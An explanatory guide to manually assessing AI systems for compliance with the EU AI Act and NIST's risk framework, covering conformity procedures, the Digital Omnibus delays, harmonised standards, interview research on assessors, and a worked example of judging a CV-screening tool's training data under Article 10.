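# Manual compliance assessment of AI systems against the EU AI Act and NIST's risk framework

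## What is a compliance assessment of an AI system, and what is it made against?

A compliance assessment of an AI system is a structured judgement of whether the system meets a stated set of rules. The rules can be law, such as the European Union's AI Act of 2024, or voluntary guidance, such as the AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). An assessment is manual when people reach the judgement themselves, working from documents, interviews and checklists.

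Some firms sell CV-screening software that scores each application against the vacancy and gives the recruiter a ranked list. From 2 December 2027, a firm that wants to put a new tool of this kind on the EU market must first show that the tool meets the AI Act. Article 2 covers anyone who places an AI system on the EU market, whether from inside or outside the Union, as shown in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which marks the latest amendments. Under the Act, the firm is the provider, meaning the body that develops a system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name.

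Before the CV tool goes on sale, the firm's own people compare its records with the law, decide whether the tool passes, and sign a declaration that it does. No outside inspector has to approve it. Whoever makes the judgement is the assessor, whether or not the firm employs them.

No provider has yet had to do this, because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, put off the duties on high-risk systems until December 2027 and August 2028. Most of the evidence on manual assessment therefore comes from pilots, competitions and research exercises, where no product launch depended on the result.

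### Conformity assessment, audit and certification

Conformity assessment is the narrower, legal term. Under Article 3(20) of the EU AI Act, it means showing that a high-risk system meets the rules set out in Chapter III, Section 2, according to *Conformity Assessments under the EU AI Act* (Serban, Rovilos and Demetzou, 2025), a guide for the think tank Future of Privacy Forum. The provider has to complete it before the system goes on the market or into service. Serban and colleagues point out that EU product safety law already used conformity assessments for machinery and diagnostic devices before the AI Act. The Act uses the same system, including the CE marking. It fits AI imperfectly, because assessing a hiring tool involves judging whether it treats applicants fairly and whether a recruiter could realistically overrule it, rather than taking a measurement such as the gap in a machine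 guard.

An audit is an examination of a system or an organisation against set criteria, usually by someone who did not build it, ending in a report of findings. People use the word loosely, for anything from a statistical test of bias to a full inspection. In the AI Act's conformity procedures, audits have a narrower role. A notified body carries them out periodically to check that a provider still follows its approved quality procedures. Notified bodies are independent organisations that a national authority has designated to carry out conformity assessments.

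Certification means that a third party attests to a result. A company can, for example, have its management of AI certified against the international standard ISO/IEC 42001. That certificate covers the organisation and does not replace a conformity assessment of a particular system. The CV firm's procedure under the Act ends in a declaration that the firm itself signs. If the firm advertised its tool as "certified under the AI Act", it would be claiming a certificate that this procedure does not produce.

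Any of these assessments is manual if a person makes the judgments. An assessor may use software to measure how often the CV tool wrongly rejects women and men, but the assessment is still manual because a person decides whether the difference between the two error rates is acceptable. The Act leaves a lot to that person's judgment. Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy and Article 10 requires data that are "sufficiently representative", but neither sets a threshold.

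### What the AI Act requires

The assessor first decides whether the system needs a conformity assessment. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview describes four levels of risk. The top level covers nine practices that the Act bans, including social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces. The second covers high-risk systems, the only ones that need a conformity assessment. The third covers systems with transparency duties, such as chatbots, and the fourth covers everything else, for which the Act sets no rules.

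A system can be high-risk in two ways. Article 6(1) covers a system that is a product, or a safety component of a product, under one of the EU product laws in Annex I, if that law requires a third-party conformity assessment. Article 6(2) covers a system with one of the uses listed in Annex III, which fall into eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. The European Commission gives CV-sorting software as an example for employment.

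Article 6(3) makes an exception for Annex III systems that pose no significant risk of harm, for instance because they perform a narrow procedural task. Software that only converts CVs into a common format might qualify, but a tool that ranks applicants will not, because a system that profiles people is always high-risk. A provider who relies on the exception has to document the reasoning and register the system. The Digital Omnibus shortened the registration form but kept the duty to document the reasoning, so an authority can still ask to see it.

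Once the answer is "high-risk", seven articles supply the substance of the assessment:

- Under Article 9 the provider runs a risk management system through the whole life of the product, identifying foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights and testing whether its countermeasures work.
- Under Article 10 it trains and tests the system on data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible, and it looks for biases in them.
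- Under Article 11 it writes the technical documentation before the system goes on the market, and keeps it up to date.
- Under Article 12 the system automatically logs events, so that someone can later trace what happened.
- Under Article 13 the provider supplies instructions from which the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, can interpret the output and learn its limits.
- Under Article 14 people must be able to oversee the system in use, which includes ignoring or reversing its output and stopping it.
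- Under Article 15 the system reaches an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and keeps to it throughout its life.

The technical documentation is especially important because the assessor looks there for proof of the other six requirements. Annex IV sets its minimum contents. It opens with a general description that covers the system's purpose and version, the hardware and software it works with, and the instructions for use. The longest item covers development, and in it the provider explains its design choices and assumptions, what the system optimises for, where the training data came from, how staff labelled and cleaned the data, and how it tested the system. The provider must include test reports dated and signed by the people responsible. The CV firm, for instance, would have to record whose past hiring decisions its model was trained on.

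Annex IV also covers the system's known limits, including its accuracy for particular groups of people. The provider explains why the chosen performance metrics suit the system, and describes the risk management system and changes over the life of the product. The provider then lists the technical standards it has applied and attaches its declaration of conformity and its plan for monitoring the system after sale.

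### Internal control and assessment by a notified body

Article 43 of the Act sets out two procedures for assessing compliance. The provider assesses its own system under internal control (Annex VI), and a notified body assesses it under the Annex VII procedure.

Annex VI, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, gives the provider three tasks. First, the provider verifies that its quality management system complies with Article 17. In practice, this means the company has written procedures for things like design control, testing, data handling and incident reporting, and has decided who is accountable for them. Second, it examines the technical documentation to assess whether the AI system meets the requirements in Articles 9 to 15. Third, it verifies that the actual design and development process and the monitoring after sale are consistent with the documentation. At the CV firm,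 this third task might mean asking the engineers whether the training data in the file are the data they actually used.

Annex VI does not explain how to do any of this. It has no list of questions, compulsory test or form for recording the reasoning, and it does not require the assessor to come from outside the development team. Two firms could follow it exactly and do very different amounts of work, so an assessor needs a protocol, a written procedure that sets out which questions to ask, whom to ask and what evidence to collect.

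When the provider is satisfied that the system complies, it signs the EU declaration of conformity and affixes the CE marking. It also registers the system, in most cases in a public EU database, and keeps the file for ten years. Any outside scrutiny comes afterwards. A national market surveillance authority can demand the documentation and fine a provider that has broken its obligations up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, with lower ceilings for smaller firms.

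Under Annex VII, the provider applies to a notified body, an outside assessor that examines the same questions with more power to obtain evidence. The notified body assesses the quality management system and then the technical documentation. Where necessary, it gets full access to the training, validation and testing data. It can demand further evidence or tests, and must run adequate tests itself if the provider's do not satisfy it. It can also get access to the trained model and its parameters, but only on a reasoned request and after all other reasonable means have proved insufficient.

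If the system passes, the notified body issues a certificate, which lasts at most four years for an Annex III system and five for a product under Annex I. If the system fails because of its training data, the provider has to retrain it before applying again. After certification, the notified body carries out periodic audits, and the provider must seek approval for changes that could affect compliance. The assessment itself consists mainly of people reading an Annex IV file and judging it against Articles 9 to 15.

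The kind of system determines the route:

| System | Route under Article 43 | Duties apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Annex III, every area except biometrics (the CV tool is here) | Internal control | 2 December 2027 |
| Annex III, biometrics | Internal control if the provider fully applies harmonised standards or common specifications; otherwise a notified body | 2 December 2027 |
| Products under the laws in Annex I, Section A, such as medical devices, lifts and toys | The procedure in the product law, with the AI Act's requirements added | 2 August 2028 |

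Notified bodies will therefore assess few Annex III systems. Software that scores exams, sifts job applicants or rates borrowers goes through internal control, and only biometric systems can go to a notified body. When police, immigration or asylum authorities are to use a biometric system, the market surveillance authority takes the notified body's place.

Under either of the Act's procedures, a substantial modification of the system requires a new conformity assessment. If a system keeps learning after sale, its provider can avoid a new assessment at every update by describing the planned changes in advance, in both the original assessment and the technical documentation.

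### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The AI Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for Annex III systems and 2 August 2027 for products. The Digital Omnibus postponed both dates when it entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first of them. According to its recitals, the delay was due to the late arrival of standards and the late establishment of national authorities. The new dates are fixed and will not change if the standards come early or late.

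A transition rule in Article 111(2) will reduce the number of early assessments. Systems already on the market when the duties begin fall under the Act only if their design changes significantly afterwards. According to the recitals in the Official Journal of the European Union, once a provider has lawfully placed a single unit on the market, it can keep selling units of the same type and model without certification as long as the design stays the same. A CV tool that goes on sale in November 2027 and never changes much could stay on sale indefinitely without a conformity assessment. But providers and deployers of systems for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design doesn't change.

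The amendment reworded only paragraph 3 of Article 43, which covers products. The choice of procedure for biometric systems and the rule of internal control for the rest of Annex III did not change. Paragraph 3 now states that the assessment of a product must cover the quality management system under Article 17, and that the product law's procedure applies when a system is both a regulated product and an Annex III use. Notified bodies that already work under a product law may also assess AI requirements if they have shown the necessary competence and independence, but they must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028.

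Some product laws let manufacturers skip assessment by a notified body if they follow harmonised standards. Under the same paragraph, these manufacturers keep that option only if they also apply harmonised standards or common specifications covering all the AI requirements. They cannot currently do so because the necessary standards are not available.

The Omnibus changes the documentation duties only modestly and leaves the wording of Annexes IV, VI and VII intact. Small and medium-sized enterprises could already supply the Annex IV information in simplified form, and the Omnibus extends this option to "small mid-caps", firms that have outgrown the EU definition of a medium-sized enterprise. The Commission must draw up a form for this purpose, and notified bodies must accept it. When a firm turns someone else's AI system into a high-risk one, the original provider must now give the firm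 enough documentation to assess compliance, tell it about known failure modes and grant it targeted technical access, unless that provider has clearly ruled out high-risk use.

By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify where existing product laws protect people at least as well as Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 of the AI Act, so that providers can drop the duplicate requirements. Until it does, someone preparing the assessment of a medical device cannot be sure which of the Act's requirements will apply in full. Machinery is no longer part of this process because the Omnibus moved it to Section B of Annex I. The Commission will write the AI requirements into the machinery regulation instead.

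### Harmonised standards, and working without them

Harmonised standards are supposed to give practical meaning to phrases like "appropriate level of accuracy". These are European technical standards that the European Commission requests and the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC write. Publication by CEN and CENELEC does not by itself give a standard legal effect. The Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the Commission first checks whether the finished standard accurately reflects the law, then has its reference published in the Official Journal. From then on, a provider who follows the standard has a presumption of conformity with the requirements it covers, and an authority that disagrees has to rebut that presumption.

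The AI standards are late. The Commission asked for them in May 2023 with a deadline of April 2025, then extended it to August 2025. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), in an update of 21 October 2026, reports that CEN and CENELEC missed both deadlines. By that date, the Official Journal had cited only one of the standards, EN 18286:2026, on quality management systems. It was adopted on 12 July 2026 and cited on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026).

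EN 18286 changes less for an assessor than CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) suggests with its claim that "This standard changes everything". The standard supports Article 17, so the CV firm can use it to check its quality management system. The firm can't use it to decide whether its training data are representative enough or its error rates low enough, and those judgements are harder.

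Standards for some of these matters exist as drafts. CEN-CENELEC sent three to national members for comment in May 2026: *AI Risk Management* (2026); *prEN 18282* (2026), on cybersecurity, with publication forecast for January 2027; and *prEN 18229-1* (2026), on logging, with publication forecast for 30 May 2027. EN 18286 took three months to go from adoption to citation. At that pace, the logging standard would take legal effect around the end of August 2027, about three months before the duties on Annex III systems begin, which leaves no room for the kind of delay that has already happened twice.

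The process has also drawn criticism for its secrecy. In November 2026 the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the drafting more transparent, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

The gap affects biometrics most. The provider of a face recognition system, for example, may choose internal control only if it applies harmonised standards, or common specifications that the Commission can adopt in their place, to show that the system meets the requirements in Section 2. EN 18286 does not cover that section. If no standards or specifications that cover it are ready in time, every new biometric system in Annex III will have to be assessed by a notified body or the authority that acts in place of one.

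The CV firm may use internal control with or without harmonised standards. Because it has applied none, Annex IV requires it to describe in detail the solutions it adopted to meet each requirement, and to list any other standards or specifications it used. The firm therefore has to argue that, for instance, its test for bias was adequate, and the assessor has to judge that argument on its merits.

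Several sources can help the assessor, though none carries a presumption of conformity. Besides the Act itself and its recitals, draft standards show where technical opinion is heading, and international standards such as ISO/IEC 42001 offer established practice. The Commission also writes guidelines. Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act* (2026), a note by an Irish law firm, reported in June 2026 on a draft about how to classify high-risk systems, and the Commission still has to issue guidelines on applying Articles 8 to 15. Among private guides, the one by Serban and colleagues covers both whether the Act applies and how to check each of the seven articles, but it was written in April 2025 and its dates are now wrong. An assessor who uses any of these sources should record which version, because a later standard may set different requirements.

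### NIST's framework

NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) in January 2023 as voluntary guidance for organisations that build or use AI. The framework groups its advice under four functions (govern, map, measure and manage) and leaves each organisation to decide how much risk it will tolerate. NIST does not certify anyone against the framework, which sets no pass mark for AI systems. The CV firm could still use it to organise its risk work, and an assessor could report how closely the firm follows it. That report might well provide useful evidence for the file under Article 9, but it would not give the firm a presumption of conformity with the AI Act.

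## What evidence do assessors use, and what do they say about their work?

The assessor at the CV firm can gather evidence about the system by reading its Annex IV file and interviewing colleagues. Researchers also use interviews, but they question assessors and companies to learn how people do this work. Their studies do not show whether a particular system complies.

The people in these studies drew on voluntary audits, on other laws and partly on what they expected to happen. None of them was describing a conformity assessment that the AI Act required.

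### What assessors say they read

Marino, Hunter and colleagues (2026) interviewed six compliance experts while building *AIReg-Bench*, a benchmark (a fixed set of test cases with a scoring rule) for language models that judge compliance with the AI Act. They asked which materials the experts consult in an assessment, or would expect an assessor to consult, so that the benchmark's invented documents would resemble real ones.

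The experts agreed that these materials have no universal standard yet. They most often named summaries of the system and of how the company developed it. These included model cards, which set out a model's purpose, performance and limits, and data cards, which do the same for a dataset. They also named accounts of how the company prepared its data and trained the model, and of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. Finally, they named descriptions of governance and of the guardrails around the system.

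Some of the six said that a company might compile these materials specifically for the assessment, from business records and staff interviews, and might merge several into one technical document. The assessor then works mainly from that document and asks for more as questions come up. According to Marino and colleagues, this often means a long dialogue between lawyers, technical staff and regulators. Many of the experts considered the Act's provisions on technical documentation among the clearest guidance available.

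Marino and colleagues also drew on interviews by Li and Goel, whose 2025 article in the *International Journal of Accounting Information Systems* covers the auditability of AI and the readiness of auditors. According to Marino and colleagues, the assessors in those interviews called technical documentation "the most important factor" in judging whether a system complies, and the six experts largely agreed. Assessors may also use source code and transcripts of staff interviews, which the benchmark leaves out for simplicity.

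*The emergence of artificial intelligence ethics auditing* (Schiff, Kelley and Camacho Ibáñez, 2024), a larger study, found less orderly practice. It draws on interviews with 34 people at 23 private-sector organisations in seven countries, conducted between April and August 2022. Most worked for outside firms that review a client's AI against ethical principles, industry standards or regulation. Their audits followed the planning, performing and reporting stages of financial auditing, but the work within each stage varied widely. Even auditors who started with a standard framework adapted it to the client and the system, and they often produced a different set of documents from one audit to the next.

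The auditors repeatedly had trouble getting access to evidence. They could validate a model thoroughly only if the client could share the model and its data, and more often they assessed only the outputs. An audit could take from a few weeks to more than a year, depending partly on when the client's staff and evidence were available. One American auditor described friction between teams on a project where data scientists were reluctant to hear others' opinions. For her, success in that project meant getting the data scientists to explain their work in terms that compliance staff and managers could follow.

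The auditors talked mainly to technical staff and, in sectors such as finance, also to risk, compliance and legal staff. They were much less likely to involve the public or vulnerable groups. An assessment of the CV tool done this way would leave out the applicants, including a disabled applicant who knows that such software misreads gaps in employment. Almost every audit ended in a technical report, but Schiff and colleagues found that these reports were almost entirely for the client's own use, so outsiders have little chance to see what evidence an auditor relied on.

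### What companies are unsure about

*European AI Standards* (Kilian, Jäck and Ebel, 2025) draws on interviews with 23 European organisations with between 5 and about 4,000 employees, including the model developer Mistral and the defence company Helsing. The companies were unsure what evidence would demonstrate compliance, especially for bias testing and for robustness, a model's ability to keep working when conditions change. One manufacturer could clearly document how it had developed its systems but did not know which methods of validating their performance an assessor would accept. The Act requires both, and a good development record does not show that the product performs well enough.

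Other companies could not tell which rules their evidence had to satisfy. A healthcare provider knew that medical device law covered its imaging tools, but the rules became less clear once it added language processing. A legal technology start-up struggled to reconcile the duty to keep logs with professional secrecy laws that differ between countries. An assessor who finds gaps in that firm's logs would need to ask whether secrecy laws are the reason.

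Two of the three authors have a commercial interest in the subject. Kilian runs CertifAI, an AI testing company, and sits on the board of the German AI Association. Ebel also works at CertifAI. OECD's *Making digital regulation work* presents the research as a study by that association and the General Catalyst Institute. These ties are a reason for caution about the study's call for later deadlines. They are less of a reason to doubt the manufacturer's difficulty, since EN 18286 does not specify how to validate a model either.

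*Solutions & Challenges of AI Practitioners in AI Act Compliance* (Lawo, Neifer and colleagues, 2025) reports similar questions from interviews with seven practitioners in Germany in July and August 2024, as the Act was coming into force. A product manager at a retail software company expected two firms to assess the same facts differently. He asked, "What will actually be audited?" and said nobody could check the requirements as the Act worded them.

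Another interviewee wondered whether human oversight under the Act meant a person on duty round the clock or someone who looks at a report on Mondays. On the stricter reading, the assessor of the CV tool might want staffing rotas and proof that recruiters have been trained, while on the looser one a signed weekly report might be enough. An engineer at a property company expected to build extra software around an AI system to record its use and store the records in an "audit-proof" form.

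Complaints about vague rules are common across research on software and regulation. *Tailoring EU AI Act Requirements from a System's Documentation* (2026) cites a review by Kosenkov and colleagues in which 255 studies reported some challenge with compliance, and 96 of those identified abstract regulations as a challenge.

### How much weight the interviews can bear

The interview samples are small, and the participants largely selected themselves. Schiff and colleagues contacted 100 people found through LinkedIn, company websites and their own networks, and about a third took part. Lawo and colleagues advertised on LinkedIn and Reddit, approached people at events and relied on participants' own assessment of their expertise. All seven participants were men living in Germany, and only one had a degree in IT. The *AIReg-Bench* appendix on its six experts does not explain how the researchers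 found them. People who volunteer for such interviews are probably more interested in AI regulation than most of their colleagues, and some earn their living from it.

Related studies have the same limits:

- Ojewale, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure*, interviewed 35 audit practitioners, but mainly about their software tools.
- *Simplifying European AI Regulation* (2025) draws on 15 interviews and a workshop with 15 people, whom the researchers chose to get a broad range of views.
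- *From Obligation to Specification* (2026) reports on ten expert interviews in which the interviewer presented a proposal for checking requirements with AI agents, which may have influenced the answers.
- *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026) includes interviews with four practitioners, all in e-commerce, about the evidence they would need before acting on an audit finding.

Interviews like these can show that a problem exists, such as some auditors having to work without access to the model, but not what proportion of audits it affects. The complaint about unclear rules is more credible than most of the findings because it came from auditors in several countries in 2022, from German practitioners in 2024 and from companies across Europe by early 2025.

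### What each kind of evidence can show

**Documents** are the only practical source for much of what an assessor needs to know, such as a system's intended purpose and the reasons for its design. They also let the assessor cover all the requirements in a reasonable time. But the provider writes the technical documentation to demonstrate compliance, so it has an incentive to present the system favourably. A complete file shows that someone dealt with each heading in Annex IV, but the statements under those headings may be false or may describe a different version from the one on sale.

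**Code and logs** are closer to the system itself. An assessor can read the code to check which fields the CV tool removes from an application before scoring it. The code reveals much less about how the trained model ranks people, because that depends on numerical parameters the model learned from data. Logs show what happened and when, but only for events the developers chose to record. Before a new product goes on sale, the only logs come from tests and pilots, which may not show much about how busy recruiters will use it.

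**Tests** provide direct evidence of behaviour. The assessor could submit pairs of CVs that are identical except for the applicant's name and compare the scores. The result applies to the version and cases tested, so a tool that passes in English may still fail on CVs translated from Polish.

Testing a system only from the outside can miss information that an assessor needs to check the developer's claims, according to research cited in *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports* (2026). The paper adds that access to a model's internals does not guarantee usable evidence, because an assessor may receive a technical analysis that is readable but irrelevant to the question. Assessors therefore need to check the analysis for relevance too.

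**Staff interviews** can uncover what nobody wrote down, such as a disagreement about whether to release the product or a test the team skipped to meet a deadline. But staff may misremember, or protect themselves and their employer. In an assessment under internal control, the interviewer may be their colleague.

In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) combine these kinds of evidence. Their procedure uses interviews to examine how an organisation built a system, and data, models and experimental results to examine the system itself. It includes questions for managers and developers, and for end users and affected communities, whom the auditors in the study by Schiff and colleagues often left out. Kim and colleagues call the two sources of evidence "complementary but incomplete". They assume, without trying to prove it, that good processes lead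 to better systems, so an assessor should not treat a convincing account of careful work as proof of low error rates.

### Checking one source against another

Annex VI requires the assessor to verify that the file matches the actual development process, so the assessor has to compare the file with other evidence. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) proposes a procedure for a related problem, checking whether staff understand research that AI has helped to automate. The auditors first study the specifications, code, test results, decision records and commit records (the dated history of changes to the code). Then they ask the person responsible open questions, repeat the answers back to check their own understanding, and follow up. This order also suits a compliance assessment, because an assessor who has already read the records is more likely to notice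 an answer that conflicts with them.

Suppose the CV firm's file states that the team removed graduation dates from the training data because they reveal an applicant's age. The assessor could ask the data engineer how the team prepared the CVs, without mentioning dates, and see whether the engineer brings them up. The assessor could then find the change in the commit records and compare its date with the date of the training run. If the team made the change three weeks after training the model now on offer, the file matches the current code but is wrong about that model, which was trained on CVs that still included graduation dates.

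Even if the dates match, the tool may disadvantage older applicants, because a model can infer age from the length of a career. Only a test would reveal that. *Rethinking Data Quality for AI-Driven Systems* (2026), which draws on interviews with practitioners, mostly in the car industry, recommends matching evidence to the claim it supports. The code here supports the claim that the team removed the dates, but different evidence is needed to show that the tool treats older applicants fairly.

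The assessor could check other statements in the file in the same way:

| Statement in the file | What the assessor could do | Problem this might uncover |
|---|---|---|
| Error rates for women and men are similar | Rerun the test on the version for sale | The firm tested an earlier version |
| The training data represent the applicants | Compare the dataset with records of applicants in the intended market | Most of the CVs came from one large employer |
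| Recruiters can overrule the ranking | Watch recruiters use the tool and read the pilot logs | Overruling takes so long that nobody does it |
| The system logs every ranking | Run a ranking and look for the entry | Logging is off by default |

Agreement between two sources means less when they have the same origin. Some of the experts told Marino and colleagues that a company may compile its technical document partly from staff interviews. If an engineer supplied the section on data and the assessor then interviews the same engineer, the assessor gets the same person's account twice. A log that the system generated at the time, or a test that the assessor runs independently, is a better check.

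When the document that should support an answer does not exist, auditors in a comprehension audit can ask the person for other evidence of understanding. An assessor working under the AI Act can also use a spoken explanation to find out what happened, but the provider must still add the missing information to the technical documentation before the system goes on the market.

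## How does a manual protocol turn the EU AI Act into questions that can be checked?

Annex VI of the AI Act contains no questions, so a protocol has to split each of the Act's duties into points that a specific person can confirm with specific evidence.

A detailed early example is *capAI* (Floridi, Holweg and colleagues, 2022), a University of Oxford procedure published in March 2022, more than two years before the Act became law. Floridi and colleagues wrote it mainly for providers that assess their own systems, although a notified body could also use it. It has three parts: an internal review protocol of 40 items, a summary datasheet for the EU's public database, and an optional external scorecard for customers and other outsiders. The later Synergy4AI checklist adapts capAI's items.

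They call their approach ethics-based auditing, which means checking an organisation and its systems against stated ethical principles as well as the law. Before writing the protocol, they collected 106 cases in which AI systems caused public controversy by violating social norms. Half involved intrusions into privacy, about 30% involved bias, and 14% involved decisions that nobody could explain. They traced most of these failures to the data, and the protocol has items on data for a system's development, operation and retirement.

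### The internal review protocol

The 40 items cover five stages of a system's life, and the team should complete them in the order of those stages. Each item is a statement to confirm, and specifies who should respond and what supporting information they should provide.

| Stage | Items | Subjects | Respondents (number of items) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 1–9 | The organisation's values, responsibility for upholding them, the system's objectives, performance criteria, environmental impact | Top manager (5), project manager (4) |
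| Development | 10–20 | Data, data protection, choice of model, validation, performance in training | Project manager (9), data scientist (2) |
| Evaluation | 21–31 | Tests on unseen data, patterns of failure, plans for release, performance in real use | Product owner (5), data scientist (4), project manager (2) |
| Operation | 32–38 | Changes in the data, decline of the model, monitoring, updates, complaints | Product owner (6), top manager (1) |
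| Retirement | 39–40 | Risks of switching the system off, treatment of leftover data | Product owner (1), top manager (1) |

Some items need only a short answer, such as item 5, where the top manager names the person who must make sure that systems follow the organisation's values. Others need technical work. For item 24, "Patterns of failure have been identified", the data scientist provides evidence such as error curves or a study of the model's wrong predictions.

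Several items depend on earlier ones. The team defines its performance criteria before development starts (item 8), then compares the model with those criteria in training (item 20), in testing (item 26) and in real use (item 31). The CV firm might decide at the start that its tool may wrongly reject no more than 10% of suitable applicants in any age group. If the rate is 6% in training, 9% in testing and 15% with the first recruiters, the tool passes items 20 and 26 and fails item 31. The firm would then find it hard to switch to a more flattering measure, because its original criterion is on record. The evidence for item 31 would have to come from a pilot, because a conformity assessment has to come before the sale.

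Naming the respondents also gives the assessor a list of people to interview. But all four work for the provider, and none is a lawyer, a recruiter or a job applicant. The project manager answers 15 items, including the one on data protection law and two on whether the model is good enough. Floridi and colleagues say that an auditor must be independent of the people under audit, so someone else should assess the project manager's answers.

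They also say that the procedure satisfies all the requirements for internal control, but the 40 items leave some of them out. The first task in Annex VI is to verify the quality management system, and no item covers one. The nearest is item 4, on a governance framework for AI projects. The items also don't cover whether a person can overrule or stop the AI system (Article 14), whether the instructions allow the deployer to interpret its output (Article 13), or whether it logs events automatically (Article 12). Items 2 and 9, on publicising the organisation's values and assessing environmental impact, have no counterpart in Articles 9 to 15. The CV firm could therefore complete the whole protocol without complying with the Act, or fail item 9 and still comply.

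An assessor can fill some of these gaps from other sources. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, includes a self-assessment questionnaire in its guideline on human oversight. AESIA presents the recommendations in its companion guideline on risk management as practical help until harmonised standards are available, and it promises an update to reflect the Digital Omnibus.

### The datasheet and the scorecard

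The summary datasheet has twelve fields, which Floridi and colleagues took from the draft Act's list of information for the public database. They include the provider's contact details, the system's trade name and intended purpose, whether it is on the market, the countries of sale, and a copy of the declaration of conformity. No field is devoted to performance, although the executive summary describes the datasheet as covering it.

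The external scorecard draws more heavily on the protocol, which the team must finish first. It has four sections: purpose, values, data and governance. Floridi and colleagues do not match individual items to these sections, but the contents suggest the following links:

| Section | Items that supply it | Possible entry for the CV tool |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | 6 | Ranks applications against a vacancy |
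| Values | 1 | Equal treatment, openness |
| Data | 10, 13 | Past applications from client employers; how the firm obtained consent; whether the tool uses protected attributes such as sex or age |
| Governance | 5, 35–37 | The person responsible, an address for complaints, dates of the last and next reviews |

None of these sections includes the data scientist's test results. The sample scorecard in *capAI* describes an invented shopping recommender that uses customers' gender and age. The scorecard lists fairness among the company's values but gives no figures for how the system treats different groups. A rejected applicant who read a similar card for the CV tool would learn where to complain, but not how often the tool wrongly rejects people of their age. Those results stay in the internal protocol, which the firm keeps confidential unless a contract or legal dispute requires disclosure.

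Floridi and colleagues also suggest adding an overall risk score but give no formula for it, so two assessors with the same 40 answers could reach different scores.

### From Article 10 to a finding

Article 10(3) requires data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the system's intended purpose. Under the corresponding item in *capAI*, item 11, the project manager confirms that the team has checked its data for representativeness, relevance, accuracy, traceability and completeness.

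Suppose the CV firm has 60,000 past applications and plans to sell its tool to employers in Germany and Poland. Item 11 doesn't specify whom the data should represent, so the assessor has to decide that first. Because Article 10 refers to the intended purpose, the data should represent the people likely to apply to employers in both countries, not just those who applied to the firm's existing clients.

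The assessor then requests the evidence. For item 11, Floridi and colleagues suggest a data impact assessment and give two templates as examples, one of them from CNIL, the French data protection authority. A privacy template is unlikely to be enough. In a later chapter they warn that audit methods rooted in data protection, including CNIL's, tend to cover only certain concerns, such as privacy. The assessor should also ask for:

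- a list of the datasets, with their sources, dates and versions (item 10 already requires a list of the data)
- a comparison of the people in the data with the expected applicants, and the source of the figures for those applicants
- a record of missing values and what the team did about them
- the results of any search for proxies, which are details such as a postcode or a career gap that can stand in for a protected attribute
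- the name of the person who did the check, and the date.

The reference chapters of *capAI* help the assessor read this material by explaining several ways a dataset can misrepresent people. In coverage bias, the dataset describes a different population from the one the model will be used on. In participation bias, some groups drop out more often than others, as might happen if older applicants were less willing to let the firm keep their CVs. Missing values can also distort the data. If applicants with long career gaps tend to leave out their employment dates, filling in typical dates would hide those gaps.

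The firm's comparison might look like this:

| Group | Share of the firm's data | Expected share of applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 47% | 50% |
| People over 50 | 11% | 18% |
| Applicants with CVs in Polish | 1% | 20% |

The Act sets no maximum gap, so the assessor must decide which of these differences matter. The gap for women is small. People over 50 are underrepresented, but the firm still has 6,600 of their applications, enough to measure how well the tool works for them. The firm has only 600 CVs in Polish. Floridi and colleagues describe a common data split of half for training, a quarter for tuning the model and a quarter for the final test. That would leave 150 Polish CVs for the test, 30 of them from suitable applicants if one in five were suitable.

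Suppose the tool wrongly rejects six of those 30, or 20%. With so few people, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 10% to 37%. If the tool wrongly rejects 12% of suitable applicants who write in German, the firm cannot tell whether it treats Polish speakers about equally or rejects them three times as often. The assessor could write the finding as follows:

> Under Article 10(3) (item 11), the data are not sufficiently representative for the tool's intended use in Germany and Poland. Only 600 of the firm's 60,000 applications are in Polish, and the final test included 30 suitable applicants with Polish CVs, too few to show whether the tool works as well for them as for others. Before sale, the firm must either restrict the tool to applications in German or collect more Polish applications, retrain the tool and repeat the test.

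If the firm chooses the restriction, it has to change the intended purpose in its technical documentation and instructions for deployers. The same 60,000 applications might then be representative enough, because the tool would no longer be used to assess the people missing from them.

Other answers to item 11 would lead to different findings:

| What the project manager supplies | How the assessor might treat it |
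|---|---|
| A statement that the team checked the data and found no problems | A gap in the evidence, because nobody can tell what the team compared |
| A comparison with applicants to the firm's existing clients | A gap, because the new customers may attract different people |
| A comparison for an earlier version of the dataset | A gap until the firm repeats it for the data behind the version on sale |
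| A shortfall that the team found and left alone | A failure under item 12, which requires the team to address the risks it finds |
| A comparison with labour statistics for both countries, with error rates for each group | Good evidence of compliance, if the assessor can reproduce the figures |

The tool could still favor men after training on perfectly representative data if the recruiters whose decisions it learned from did. Floridi and colleagues call this historical bias and note that good sampling does not remove it. The assessor therefore has to continue to item 23, where the data scientist tests the model on protected attributes.

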